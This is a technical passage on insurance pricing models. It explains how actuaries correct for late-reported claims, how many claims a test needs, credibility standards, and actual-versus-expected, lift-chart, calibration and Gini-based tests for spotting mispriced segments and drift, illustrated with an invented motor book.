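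Actuaries correct for missing claims by looking at how counts from earlier periods grew. Suppose the motor insurer had recorded 340 claims from a past quarter by the time it ended, 392 three months later, and 400 three months after that, when the count stopped growing. The ratios between successive counts, 392/340 = 1.153 and 400/392 = 1.020, are called development factors. Their product is 1.176, so the insurer can expect a new quarter's final count to be about 1.176 times the count at the end of the quarter. Equivalently, about 85% of the claims have been reported by then. The standard version of this method, called the chain ladder, averages such factors over many past periods.

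In the first three months after the advice has spread, the model predicts 300 claims from the early-buyer group's 20,000 cars, based on a rate of 6% a year. The true rate is 7.2%, which produces 360 claims. By the end of those three months, the insurer has heard of 85% of them, or 306.

The insurer should have received about 85% of the quarter's claims by now. The model predicts 300 claims in total, so 255 should have been reported, and the 306 on file give an A/E of 306/255, or 1.20, a true excess of 20%. Dividing 306 by 300 gives a misleading A/E of 1.02, because it compares the claims reported so far with all the claims predicted for that quarter, including those not yet reported. Scaling up the reported claims also gives 1.20, since 306 × 1.176 is 360, and 360/300 is 1.20.

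If the price were correct, chance would produce a gap this big in about one quarter in a thousand. This assumes that claims happen independently of each other, so their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For 255 expected reports, the standard deviation is about 16, and the 51 extra reports are 3.2 times that.

The correction relies on customers reporting claims as quickly as they used to. If the insurer had launched a phone app and customers now reported 90% of claims by the end of the quarter, the right comparison would be 306/270, or 1.13. A correct price would then produce 270 reports against the old expectation of 255, an apparent excess of 6%. But faster reporting could not account for all of the early buyers' excess, because even if every customer had reported immediately, a correct price would lead to only about 300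 reports.

A bigger weakness is using a single set of factors for all customers. Suppose two groups of businesses have the same claim frequency, but one reports 60% of its claims in the first year and the other 50%. With one shared factor, the slower group's claim frequency will look 17% lower than the faster group's. An actuary searching for rating factors may well find one that predicts slow reporting and give a discount for it.

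### Estimating occurrence and reporting together

Crevecoeur and colleagues built a model to deal with this. It gives each policy an expected number of claims, λ(x), that depends on the customer's characteristics x, and a set of reporting shares, pⱼ(x), which can depend on them too. The number of claims that a policy produces and the customer reports in the j-th year then follows a Poisson distribution with mean:

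λ(x) × pⱼ(x)

Here p₁ is the share reported in the year of the accident, p₂ the share reported in the year after, and so on up to a maximum delay. The shares add up to 1.

Nobody knows the total number of claims for recent periods, and few reports could mean either few accidents or customers who are slow to report them. The model is therefore fitted in repeated rounds. Each round fills in the missing claims using the latest estimates, then refits λ and p as though the data were complete.

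The early-buyer quarter can be calculated by hand if the 85% reporting share is taken as known. The model predicts 300 claims, of which 15%, or 45, should still be unreported. Adding those to the 306 already reported makes 351. Fifteen percent of 351 is about 53, which raises the total to 359. The next round gives just under 360, and the total settles at 360. The full model also re-estimates the reporting shares in every round, and older periods, whose reports are nearly complete, keep those estimates stable.

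In the model of the European portfolio, which had just over a million policy records from 2007 to 2016, the customer's bonus-malus level was the one characteristic that clearly affected reporting speed. Drivers move up the bonus-malus scale after claims and down after years without them, and those high on the scale took longer to report. An actuary who used the raw counts would therefore have underestimated the claim frequency of the drivers who claim most. The error is probably small in this portfolio because so few claims arrive late, but it could be large in a liability line.

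In the same data, the number of registered claims per policy rose after 2010 because of internal changes at the insurer, not because drivers had become more dangerous. Anyone looking for concept drift could mistake this rise for a change in risk. The model accounted for the rise with a separate effect for each calendar year, but a person still had to know that the insurer's changes had caused it.

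Claim costs are harder to correct than claim counts. Crevecoeur and colleagues describe the usual practice as estimating the final cost of every open claim, then fitting a pricing model to those estimates as if they were real outcomes. They warn that such a model measures effects on the estimates rather than on actual costs. If claims handlers tend to estimate higher costs for sports cars, the model will set higher prices for them, whether or not their claims end up costing more. If the estimates come from a development pattern that ignores customers' characteristics, real differences between groups will look smaller than they are.

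Treating an estimate as an outcome also hides risk when a policy covers only the top part of a loss. For example, an open claim might be equally likely to end at £4,000 or £12,000, under cover that pays whatever exceeds £10,000. The cover would pay nothing if the claim ended at the best estimate of £8,000, but it has a 50% chance of paying £2,000, which averages £1,000. Crevecoeur and colleagues avoid this problem by simulating many possible futures for each open claim and fitting the cost model to all of them, with each future counting as a fraction of a claim.

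### How many claims are enough

The early-buyer quarter was easy to test because it had hundreds of claims and a large excess. For smaller groups, it helps to work out in advance how many claims a test needs.

Let E be the number of claims the model expects and r the true A/E. Suppose the insurer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the price is right. Because only an excess worries it here, it uses a one-sided test and raises an alarm when the count is above E + 1.645√E. Suppose it also wants an 80% chance of catching a real excess, which statisticians call 80% power. If the excess is real, the count averages rE with a standard deviation of √(rE), and it has an 80% chance of landing above rE − 0.842√(rE). Setting the two thresholds equal and solving for E gives:

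E = [ (1.645 + 0.842√r) / (r − 1) ]²

For an excess of 20%, r is 1.2 and E is about 165 expected claims. The early-buyer group is expected to produce 1,200 claims a year, so it reaches that number in about seven weeks. A segment of commercial policies that expects 20 claims a year takes about eight years to reach it.

| True excess | Expected claims needed | Early buyers (1,200 a year) | Commercial segment (20 a year) |
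|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29 | 9 days | 17 months |
| 20% | 165 | 7 weeks | 8 years |
| 10% | 640 | 6 months | 32 years |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2 years | 125 years |

Halving the excess roughly quadruples the number of claims needed, because r − 1 is squared. An insurer can get an answer sooner by tolerating more false alarms. If it accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%, the commercial segment would need about 78 expected claims to detect a 20% excess, which would still take four years to arrive.

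All these times are optimistic. The insurer needs to expect 165 claims to have been reported by the date of the test. If only 85% of accidents have been reported by then, it needs 194 expected accidents, which takes about eight and a half weeks. Seven weeks is also enough only if all 20,000 cars are already insured. If the insurer tracks only policies sold since the advice appeared, and sells them at an even pace, it can expect 38 claims in the first three months and takes more than six months to reach 165.

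The calculation also assumes that the model's 6% is exact. The insurer had to estimate it from past claims, and if it used a single year's 480, the estimate has a standard error of 4.6% of its value. Allowing for that error raises the number of claims needed from 165 to about 240. The insurer also couldn't reliably detect an excess smaller than about 11%, however many new claims it collected, because its estimate of the old frequency isn't precise enough.

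The most serious problem in home insurance is that claims don't happen independently. Two windstorms, on 18 January 2018 and 18 February 2022, caused more than a quarter of the Dutch weather claims over six years. If every event caused ten claims, the variance of the count would be ten times as large and the insurer would need 1,650 expected claims instead of 165. A storm can also make a rating factor seem to increase risk when it doesn't. Detached houses are more common in the rural north of the Netherlands, so a storm that hit only the north would push up their A/E even if they withstand wind as well as other houses.

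Wilsens and colleagues add hourly weather data to their claims model and let the effects differ between severe weather and ordinary days. This improved predictions when they modelled each region separately, but not when they modelled the country as a whole. An insurer could use such a model to check whether detached houses had more claims than the wind at their address would explain, which is much more useful than checking only whether they had more claims.

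### The 1,082-claim standard

Many actuaries learn a different number, which is that a group needs 1,082 claims before its experience deserves full credibility. The idea goes back to Albert Mowbray, an American actuary who asked in 1914 how much payroll a workers' compensation insurer had to observe before its pure premium was dependable. His answer was to choose how far the observed figure may stray from the true one, and how often it must stay within that range. The usual choice became 5% either way, nine times out of ten. A normal distribution stays within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, so with n expected claims the condition is:

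1.645√n = 0.05n

This gives n = (1.645/0.05)², or 1,082 claims. Nothing specific to insurance determines that number, and a range of 10% would lower the standard to 271 claims.

Actuaries use the standard to decide when a group has enough claims to set its own price, almost regardless of everyone else's claims. They need far fewer claims to find out whether the present price is wrong. An insurer that waited for 1,082 claims before investigating would wait nine months instead of seven weeks for the early buyers, and 45 years for the commercial segment, even with that segment's claims running 20% too high.

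When a group has fewer than the standard 1,082 claims, actuaries usually give its own experience a weight of √(n/1,082), where n is its number of claims, and give the remaining weight to the existing estimate. If the early buyers make 198 claims where the model expected 165, the weight is 43% and the price rises by about 9% instead of 20%. This caution is sensible if the 20% may be partly luck, but less so if the insurer has also learned that comparison sites are telling everyone to buy early, because the formula doesn't use that information.

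The standard of 1,082 claims applies only to claim counts. For the pure premium, the standard is 1,082 × (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of claim costs divided by their average. If the standard deviation is twice the average, which is quite possible when a few claims involve serious injuries, the standard rises to about 5,400 claims. Collecting enough claims to judge costs therefore takes longer than collecting enough to judge counts, even when every bill has been settled.

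### The slow extreme: long-term care

Pricing errors in US long-term care insurance can take a long time to discover. These policies pay for help with daily tasks such as washing and dressing, at home or in a nursing home. Many customers bought them in their fifties or sixties and would not need them until their eighties, so insurers that set prices in the 1980s and 1990s had to wait decades for most of the claims.

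Long-term care insurers made large additions to their reserves in the 2010s. Genworth, one of the biggest sellers of these policies, added $531 million before tax to its reserves for existing claims in the third quarter of 2014. Unum, which had stopped selling the policies by 2012, added $698 million before tax to its long-term care reserves at the end of 2014 and another $751 million in the third quarter of 2018. General Electric, which had stopped taking on new long-term care business in 2006, announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion in January 2018, mostly because of old long-term care policies. It said it expected to put about $15 billion into its insurance reserves over seven years.

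The insurers' wrong assumptions about all their customers were to blame, rather than any single rating factor. They misjudged how many customers would drop their policies, how long those who claimed would need care, and how much interest the premiums would earn before claims arrived. Dropped policies matter a great deal because a customer who leaves after ten years has paid premiums and will never claim. If 5% of customers leave each year, 36% are still insured after 20 years, ignoring deaths. If only 1% leave each year, 82% remain, and more than twice as many people are still insured when they reach the ages at which they need care.

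A hidden proxy in these policies would have been at least as hard to find, since an insurer would have had to split the same few early claims into smaller groups. Life insurers have a similar problem with deaths, and some check medical records instead of waiting for deaths to occur. But the long-term care insurers could test some assumptions without claims. They could count how many customers dropped their policies each year, and the difference between a 5% rate and a 1% rate would have been obvious within a few years of the first sales.

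## Testing a model in use against its claims

Once enough claims have arrived, an insurer can compare them with the model's predictions. Comparing them across the whole book is easy but doesn't help much in finding a failed proxy, because it usually makes the price wrong for only some customers. Most of the work is in dividing the book into segments and deciding which segments' poor results are due to chance.

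### Actual against expected, segment by segment

An analyst can calculate an A/E for any segment, after allowing for claims that customers haven't reported yet. In the year after the advice to buy early, the A/E is 1.03 for the motor insurer's whole book, 1.20 for early buyers and 1.00 for everyone else.

Raw claim frequencies would have been misleading here, because early buyers claim less often than everyone else (7.2% against 8%) but more often than the 6% assumed in their price. Raw frequencies also mix the effects of correlated factors. If young drivers tend to own old cars, old cars will have a high claim frequency even if only the driver's age matters. The model's predictions already include the effect of age, so the A/E for old cars stays near 1 unless the price is wrong.

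The next step is to split the bad segment by a second variable. Suppose comparison sites bring in 60,000 of the 100,000 car-years. Suppose all 12,000 ordinary drivers who now buy early came through those sites, and all 8,000 careful drivers bought elsewhere.

| Actual / expected claims | Early buyers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison sites | 960 / 720 = 1.33 | 3,840 / 3,840 = 1.00 | 4,800 / 4,560 = 1.05 |
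| Other channels | 480 / 480 = 1.00 | 2,560 / 2,560 = 1.00 | 3,040 / 3,040 = 1.00 |
| Total | 1,440 / 1,200 = 1.20 | 6,400 / 6,400 = 1.00 | 7,840 / 7,600 = 1.03 |

All 240 extra claims from comparison-site customers come from 12,000 of their 60,000 car-years, and the other 48,000 are already priced correctly. Someone who looked only at sales channels would see 1.05 for comparison sites and might raise all those customers' prices by 5%.

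The same 240 extra claims are also harder to explain by chance in a smaller segment. They put the total 2.8 standard deviations above the prediction for the whole book, 6.9 for early buyers and 8.9 for early buyers from comparison sites. Narrowing the segment helps only while it removes customers whose price is right. Dividing the early buyers from comparison sites into 50 equal regions would leave 14 expected claims in each, and chance alone would move a region's A/E by about 26% either way.

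An A/E based on claim costs needs one more check, because a single huge claim can sharply raise the ratio for a small segment. Goldburd and colleagues suggest refitting a model without its most influential records to see whether the results hold. An analyst can do the same with an A/E by removing the largest claim and recalculating the ratio.

### False findings from testing many segments

An insurer with 20 rating factors of five levels each has 100 segments to check. If it tests each one for excess claims at the 5% level, a perfect model will produce five false alarms on average. If it also tests every combination of levels for each pair of factors, those 4,750 extra tests will produce more than 230 false alarms on average.

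False findings can also look serious. If 100 correctly priced segments each expect 100 claims, the highest A/E among them will typically be about 1.25 by chance alone. An insurer that raised that segment's price by a quarter would be overcharging its customers.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 4,750 cells, an excess has to reach about 4.3 standard deviations to count as significant. The excess for early buyers from comparison sites is well above that, at 8.9, but excesses in smaller segments become harder to detect. Detecting a 20% excess with 80% power takes about 670 expected claims instead of 165. For a commercial segment with 20 expected claims a year, that means 34 years of data instead of eight.

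Another approach is to search half of the policies for the worst segment, then test only that segment on the other half, which needs no correction because it is a single test. In the second half, early buyers from comparison sites would still make about 480 claims against 360 expected, 6.3 standard deviations too many. The drawback is that each half has only half the claims.

A test needs the fewest claims when the reviewer names the suspect variable before looking at the data. If the reviewer had put the purchase date on a watch list, with a note that customers might learn to buy early, the insurer could test early buyers at the ordinary 5% level and would need only the 165 expected claims. This seems to be the best practical argument for writing down what would break each link, even when the variable passes the review.

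Repeating one test over time raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many segments does. In a simulation in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), testing ten times at the 5% level raised the false-alarm rate to 21%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that daily checks will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year.

### Lift charts and double-lift charts

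A lift chart compares actual and predicted claims at different price levels, using policies that must come from a test sample. Goldburd and colleagues sort the policies by predicted pure premium, divide them into groups with equal exposure (often ten), and plot each group's average prediction next to its average actual cost. A good model's predictions match the actual costs, the costs rise from group to group, and the cheapest and most expensive groups are far apart. In their example, when policies are sorted by the current rating plan, the groups' actual costs range from 45% below average to 30% above, with a dip in the sixth group. When they are sorted by the new plan, the costs range from 60% below average to 60% above.

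Wüthrich notes that a lift chart is not a statistical test. Using more groups gives the chart finer detail, but each group has fewer claims and a less reliable average. If the motor insurer divides its 7,600 expected claims among ten groups, chance moves each group's A/E by about 3.6%, compared with about 11.5% for 100 groups. An analyst who doesn't calculate this can easily mistake random variation for a pattern.

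The chart has a bigger weakness for finding proxies, because it groups policies by price. In the invented motor book, the purchase date is the only rating factor, so early buyers have a price of their own and the error would be obvious. Real insurers use many factors, and a young early buyer with a powerful car may pay more than a middle-aged late buyer with a small one. If early buyers were equally common at every price, each group on the chart would have an A/E of about 1.03, which would look like a small general rise in claims.

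Actuaries call a model auto-calibrated if each price group covers its own claims on average. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) gives the condition for a pure premium p as:

E[Y | π(X) = p] = p

Here Y is the claim cost and π(X) is the premium for a customer with characteristics X. Auto-calibration is a sensible minimum, but an auto-calibrated model can still set the wrong price for many customers.

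*Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (Gatti, 2026) gives a small example. Half the customers cost 2 on average, a quarter cost 6 and a quarter cost 10. A model prices the first group at 2 and everyone else at 8. The customers who pay 8 cost 8 on average, so the lift chart is flawless, but half of them pay 2 too much and the other half pay 2 too little. Charging every customer 5, the overall average cost, would also produce a flawless lift chart.

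A double-lift chart avoids some of this by sorting policies by how much two models disagree. The analyst divides one model's prediction by the other's for each policy, sorts the policies by that ratio, groups them, and plots both predictions and the actual cost for each group. Goldburd and colleagues use the chart to choose between rating plans, but it can also be used to look for a failed proxy if one of the models is a challenger fitted to newer claims.

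Suppose the motor insurer fits a challenger model to half of the new year's policies. It predicts 7.2% for early buyers where the current model predicts 6%, and the two models agree on everyone else. The ratio of the two predictions is 1.2 for every early buyer, whatever their age or car. Sorting policies by this ratio into ten groups puts all the early buyers in the top two. When the insurer plots the other half of the policies, claims in those two groups are 20% above the current model's predictions.

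Wüthrich drew lift and double-lift charts for two strong models of French motor claims, a neural network and a boosted-tree model. The lift charts looked similar, with the neural network perhaps slightly better calibrated. On the double-lift chart, the boosted trees did clearly better at both ends, where the models disagreed most.

Analysts also plot residuals, the differences between actual and predicted claims, against one variable at a time. Single residuals are too noisy to read, so Goldburd and colleagues average them in groups. For a claim frequency model with a log link, the residual they use is (y − μ)/μ, where y is a policy's actual frequency and μ its predicted one. They weight each by v × μ, where v is the exposure. The average for a group is then:

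Σ vμ × [(y − μ)/μ] / Σ vμ = (Σ vy − Σ vμ) / Σ vμ = A/E − 1

Each point on the plot is the group's A/E minus one, which is 0.20 for early buyers. An insurer can plot residuals against any variable it records, whether or not the variable is in the model, including the sales channel or the date a customer first asked for a quote.

### Models that search for the errors

Nobody can look at thousands of charts, so some analysts train a second model to find where the first one is wrong. Gatti uses boosted trees for the search and tests the result on separate policies:

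1. Set aside two batches of policies that the pricing model was not fitted to.
2. Fit boosted trees to the pricing model's own training data and the first batch.
3. For each policy i in the second batch, set gᵢ to +1 if the trees predict more claims than the pricing model and to −1 if they predict fewer.
4. Calculate Zᵢ = (actual claims − predicted claims) × gᵢ, using the pricing model's predictions.
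5. Divide the average of the Zᵢ by its standard error:

T = Z̄ / (s/√n)

Here n is the number of policies in the second batch and s is the standard deviation of the Zᵢ. If every price is right, T is close to a standard normal variable, no matter how poorly the trees performed. If the trees have found real errors, actual claims tend to differ from the predictions in the direction the trees predicted, and T is large. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

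Suppose the insurer with the early-buyer book splits the new year's policies into two equal batches. The second has 10,000 car-years of early buyers, who make 120 more claims than predicted, with a standard deviation of about 27. If the trees' predictions differed from the pricing model's only for early buyers, T would be about 4.5. In practice they would also differ slightly, for no good reason, for everyone else. Those policies would count just as much, so T would fall to about 1.9, which is not quite significant. Gatti mentions that g could reflect the size of each difference as well as its direction, which would help here.

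Gatti tried the method on an artificial portfolio of 500,000 Swiss motor policies whose true claim frequencies are known. The test rejected every fitted model on all 100 simulated sets of claims. It rejected the true frequencies on only two or three sets, depending on how Gatti divided the data. An older test rejected the GLM at most once. One rejected model, a carefully tuned set of boosted trees, had looked fine on a chart of actual against predicted claims. Gatti suggests its errors may lie inside the chart's groups.

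Even good models can fail this test, so a failure doesn't show whether the error is worth fixing. To find out, the analyst still has to calculate the actual-to-expected ratio (A/E) where the trees and the pricing model disagree. Gatti also advises caution in reading those disagreements, because the trees were fitted to more data than the pricing model and their predictions also differed from the true frequencies.

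Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, test medical models that predict the risk of an event such as death. They look for patients whose true risk exceeds the prediction by more than a chosen tolerance, δ. An insurer could use a similar tolerance to ignore errors too small to matter.

The test fits several residual models to one part of the data. For each one, it sorts the remaining patients by predicted error, largest first, and keeps a running total of the actual errors beyond δ, weighted by the predicted errors. If the model being tested underestimates the risk of some group, the total climbs through that group and then levels off or falls. The test uses the highest peak across all the residual models, and the position of that peak indicates the group's size.

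Feng and colleagues simulate outcomes from the original predictions plus δ and repeat the calculation to see how high the peak could get by chance. The simulation takes the highest peak over the same set of residual models, so it corrects for having tried several. The evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of residual models, so adding more raises it only slightly. It also helps to use different kinds of models. A random forest, which is built from decision trees, did poorly at finding the errors of a model that was also built from trees.

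Their method was more than twice as likely as existing tests to detect a problem in a model of mortality risk. But it only tests whether a badly predicted group exists. Reliably identifying the group is harder, and they note that methods that do this with statistical guarantees typically need at least tens of thousands of observations.

### The Gini score and the ranking test

Brauer and colleagues propose a routine check that first tests whether the model still ranks policies by risk as well as it used to, then whether its prices are at the right level. The check doesn't require anyone to choose segments or train a challenger model.

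The ranking test uses the Gini score. Sort the policies from the highest predicted claim frequency to the lowest, and let C(α) be the share of all claims that comes from the first α of the exposure. With useless predictions, the first 10% of the exposure produces about 10% of the claims. With good ones it produces more. The score compares the area under this curve with the area under the best possible one, C*, which sorts policies by the claims they actually had:

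G = (area under C − ½) / (area under C* − ½)

Scores are low in practice because claims depend partly on luck. In the French data that Brauer and colleagues use, even the true claim frequencies score only 0.291. The score depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every price would not change it.

To judge whether a new score is unusually low, the insurer needs to know how much it varies by chance. It takes a test sample from the training period, draws the same number of policies from it at random with replacement, and calculates the score. Repeating this hundreds of times, a method called the bootstrap, gives an average m and a standard deviation σ. With 67,801 policies σ was about 0.012, but with 500 it was 0.14, half the size of the score itself. Brauer and colleagues prove that the score roughly follows a normal distribution in large samples, so the insurer can calculate:

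z = (G_new − m) / σ

p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|z|)]

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large, in either direction, if the link between inputs and claims has not changed.

The early-buyer book would probably pass this test. Its Gini score fell from 0.020 before the advice to 0.018 after, a drop of less than one standard deviation, with a p-value of about 0.35. Both scores are tiny because the model has only one rating factor. The model still ranks the two groups correctly because early buyers still claim less than everyone else, though the difference is smaller than before.

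But the comparison isn't fair. Brauer and colleagues say the new policies should have a similar mix to the old ones, and here early buyers grew from 8% of the book to 20%. If the 6% price had been right for all of them, the model would have been separating a much larger low-risk group, and its score would have risen to 0.046. The score of 0.018 is about six standard deviations below that. An insurer can find the fair benchmark by using the model's own predictions to simulate claims on the new year's policies.

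### Splitting miscalibration into a global and a local part

A model can rank customers perfectly and still charge everyone too little, so the framework's other step tests calibration. It measures the quality of predictions with the Poisson deviance, where lower is better:

S(μ) = (2/Σv) × Σ v × [μ − y + y ln(y/μ)]

The term y ln(y/μ) counts as zero for a policy without claims. Brauer and colleagues don't recommend monitoring S by itself, because it is sensitive to outliers and has no fixed scale from one dataset to another. They use a result from weather forecasting, Murphy's decomposition, which splits it into parts:

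S = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the deviance from predicting the same average for everybody. Discrimination is the improvement that the model's ranking makes possible. Miscalibration is the loss from having prices at the wrong level. To measure miscalibration, the insurer corrects the current predictions μ̂ in two ways, using the new claims:

- The balance correction changes all the predictions with one formula, ln μ_bc = β₀ + β₁ ln μ̂, and software finds the β₀ and β₁ that fit best.
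- The full recalibration, μ_rc, moves predictions up or down wherever that improves the fit, as long as no policy overtakes another in the ranking. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.

The improvement from each correction gives one part of the miscalibration:

Global part = S(μ̂) − S(μ_bc)

Local part = S(μ_bc) − S(μ_rc)

The two figures add up to the total miscalibration, S(μ̂) − S(μ_rc). The insurer then simulates claims many times as if the current prices were right and recalculates the figures for each simulation. The p-value is the share of simulations in which the figure is at least as large as the one from the actual claims.

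This test would easily detect the early-buyer problem. Correcting the early buyers' frequency from 6% to 7.2% improves the deviance by 0.00045, whereas chance alone would improve it by about 0.00002.

The label "global" could mislead the insurer. The invented book has only two prices, and β₀ and β₁ can correct both exactly, so the whole error counts as global. With many rating factors and early buyers at every price, the error would look like a 3% rise everywhere, which is also global. Brauer and colleagues say an insurer may keep the model after a purely global shift and adjust only its level. If the insurer did that here, by raising every price about 3%, early buyers would still have an A/E of 1.16 and everyone else would pay about 3% too much. An insurer should therefore check the A/E by segment before accepting that a shift is global.

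### The experiment on French motor data

Brauer and colleagues tested the framework on a well-known set of French motor liability policies. They kept the real policies but simulated the claims from a GLM, so they knew the true claim frequencies. They then fitted a slightly simpler GLM to 610,206 policies, to represent an insurer that lacks some risk factors, and monitored it on the other 67,801, which covered about 36,000 car-years and had 2,587 simulated claims.

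Next they changed the true frequencies for drivers over 30, multiplying each by:

1 + s × (age − 30)/age

The strength s was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, which raised a 60-year-old's claim frequency by 15%, 25% or 40%. The policies stayed the same, so the only change was concept drift. In a separate scenario, every driver's claim frequency rose by 10%.

| Change to the true frequencies | Gini score of the model | p-value of the ranking test |
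|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 0.624 |
| Age drift, s = 0.3 | 0.268 | 0.198 |
| Age drift, s = 0.5 | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| Age drift, s = 0.8 | 0.255 | 0.016 |
| 10% rise for everyone | 0.288 | 0.716 |

The ranking test gave a stronger signal as the age drift grew, but it missed the weakest version at the usual 5% level. As expected, it did not detect the uniform rise, because the order of the drivers had not changed. The calibration test did detect the rise (p = 0.004), and its two parts correctly showed a global change (p < 0.001) but no significant local one (p = 0.289).

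Each row of the table comes from one simulated set of claims, so the small gap between 0.021 and 0.016 doesn't mean much. The experiment also held the mix of policies fixed, which made the test easier than it would be in practice. A plain A/E by age would probably have detected even the weakest drift. That drift raised the claims of 45-year-olds by 10% and those of older drivers by more, and about 640 expected claims are enough to detect a 10% excess. The test sample had roughly four times that many, though not all from older drivers. The advantage of the ranking test is that nobody has to suspect age beforehand.

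### The case for a significance level near 0.32

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. Brauer and colleagues argue that this is too strict for monitoring, because a missed change leaves a bad model setting prices, while a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary review. In 1,000 simulations of each scenario, they found that the 0.05 level missed real drift too often, and they suggest that 0.32 or even higher seems more suitable. The 0.32 level raises an alarm whenever the score is more than one standard deviation from its average, and it would have flagged the weakest age drift, at 0.198.

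A rough calculation supports testing at the 32% level instead of the 5% level. In the weakest scenario, z was −1.29. If that is typical for drift of that size, the test detects it about 25% of the time at the 5% level and about 63% of the time at the 32% level. Suppose a review costs £20,000 and a year of unnoticed mispricing costs £720,000, as it did for the early buyers. On average, the looser level then costs an extra £5,400 in unnecessary reviews in a year without drift and saves about £270,000 in a year with drift. It is worth using if the chance of drift in a given year is above about 2%.

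The argument works only for a small number of tests. An insurer that checks one model once a year at a significance level of 0.32 will have a false alarm about every three years, which is tolerable. An insurer that checks 30 models will have about ten a year, and the level would be unusable for 4,750 cells. Brauer and colleagues deliberately don't recommend one level for everybody. They also note that an insurer interested only in deterioration can use a one-sided test, which avoids alarms when the score has improved.

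### When splitting rows changes the score

Insurers often split a policy's record into several rows, for example when the policy renews mid-year or to give each claim its own row. Splitting doesn't change the total claims, the total exposure or the weights of a Poisson GLM. But when Brauer and colleagues gave every claim in their test data its own one-day row, the model's Gini score fell from 0.289 to 0.277 and its deviance almost tripled, from 0.420 to 1.206.

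The Gini score fell because its denominator grew, even though the model and the drivers were unchanged. In the early-buyer book before the advice, the rows with claims make up 7.84% of the exposure if each claim belongs to a full-year row, but only about 0.02% if each belongs to a one-day row. The best possible curve reaches 100% of the claims at that share of the exposure, so the area under it is larger with one-day rows. The model's own curve stays the same, so the score drops from 0.0204 to 0.0188.

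In the French data the fall was about one standard deviation, which could be enough to set off an alarm at the 0.32 level. An insurer might then start a review only because its data team changed the row format between two years. Brauer and colleagues recommend combining the rows for each policyholder in both the old and new data before calculating anything. They also advise using the same version of the Gini score throughout, because versions differ in how they treat policies with equal predictions.

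### Wrong prices and the variables behind them

These tests can show that prices are wrong, and segment comparisons and residual models can also help show where. None of the tests identifies the variable that causes the error, and Brauer and colleagues leave the causes of drift to future research.

The 960 claims against 720 expected in the early-buyer table could mean that buying early no longer indicates a careful driver, or that comparison sites have started to attract worse drivers, who happen to buy early. Raising that group's price by a third would bring its A/E back to 1.00 in either case. But if the first explanation is right, the discount will also fail in the other channels once customers there hear the advice.

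Passing a calibration test doesn't show that a model has no hidden proxies. The French model that Brauer and colleagues monitored had no input for population density, although density helped determine the simulated claims. Before they added any drift, the model passed the test with a p-value of 0.56, probably in part because other inputs, such as the area code, were acting as proxies for density.

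## What claims data cannot show

Every test in the previous section compares a model's predictions with the claims of the insurer's own customers, who are not a representative sample of everyone who asked for a price. The insurer chose to accept them, they chose to pay its price, and its staff then decided which of their losses to record as claims. So a variable can misprice people without the claims showing it, or have a bad A/E ratio even though its link to claims hasn't changed.

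### Applicants the insurer turned away

A home insurer might refuse houses with flat roofs because, in its old data, they had a claim frequency of 10%, against 5% for other houses. Most of them had a type of roofing felt that leaked. Builders have since switched to better materials, and the claim frequency for flat-roofed houses has fallen to 5%. Of the insurer's 100,000 applicants a year, 10,000 have flat roofs and are refused. The other 90,000 become customers, the model predicts 4,500 claims, and 4,500 occur. The ratio of actual to expected claims (A/E) is 1.00 for the whole book and for any segment an analyst checks, since none of them contains a flat-roofed house. The insurer is turning away 10,000 good customers a year, and it has no claims data from which to discover this.

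*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* describes the same problem for any system that accepts the applicants it expects to be good. Nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have turned out, and the accepted ones are a distorted sample of future applicants. Data from exceptions can also mislead. If underwriters had accepted 200 flat-roofed houses after inspecting them, a good record for those houses would be weak evidence about houses that nobody inspected.

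The insurer can address this directly by accepting a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise decline. Accepting 5% of the flat-roofed houses would give it 500. If the model were right to predict 50 claims a year from these houses, chance would produce a count as low as 25 less than once in 10,000 years. Smaller errors take longer to detect. If the true claim frequency were 8% instead of the predicted 10%, the insurer would need enough data for the model to predict about 144 claims, which would take nearly three years to collect. When the insurer refits the model, it should count each of these houses 20 times, because each had a one in 20 chance of being accepted.

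This is fairly cheap insurance against a bad rule. If the rule was right after all, the 500 houses make 25 more claims than the ordinary price allows for. At £4,000 a claim that is £100,000, or about £1.10 per customer. The method works much less well for surgeons' liability cover, where one claim can be enormous and most of the evidence takes more than five years to arrive. (Life insurers also select applicants at random, but they mostly do it to double-check people they would have accepted.)

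Some people will object that owners of identical houses would get different answers under this scheme. Compared with a blanket refusal, though, the only people who could be worse off are existing customers, who might have to cover the extra claims. Where the rule is a cut-off on a score, an insurer could avoid the lottery by moving the cut-off slightly and tracking the newly accepted applicants. That only tests the rule near the cut-off, and it doesn't work for a yes-or-no rule such as refusing flat roofs.

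### Customers who choose by price

Customers also choose their insurer. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) gives the example of an insurer that charges smokers and non-smokers the same price. Non-smokers can pay less at a company that prices them separately, so they leave. The average cost of insuring those who stay goes up, and the insurer has to keep raising its price. Actuaries call this an adverse selection spiral.

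The same movement can hide a pricing error or make a correct price look wrong. Suppose that half of 10,000 sports car owners claim at a rate of 8% and the other half at 12%, for an average of 10%. The insurer can't tell the two groups apart, but its rivals can because they record how people drive, and they win all the safer drivers.

| Frequency in the insurer's price | A/E before the safer half leaves | A/E after |
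|---|---|---|
| 12% (too high for the group) | 1,000 / 1,200 = 0.83 | 600 / 600 = 1.00 |
| 10% (right for the group) | 1,000 / 1,000 = 1.00 | 600 / 500 = 1.20 |

An insurer that overcharged sports cars by a fifth ends up with a perfect A/E, while one that priced them correctly gets an apparent 20% error. The link between sports cars and claims has changed among the insurer's customers, though not among drivers in general, so the second insurer does need a higher price. But it would be wrong to conclude that the variable was always a bad one.

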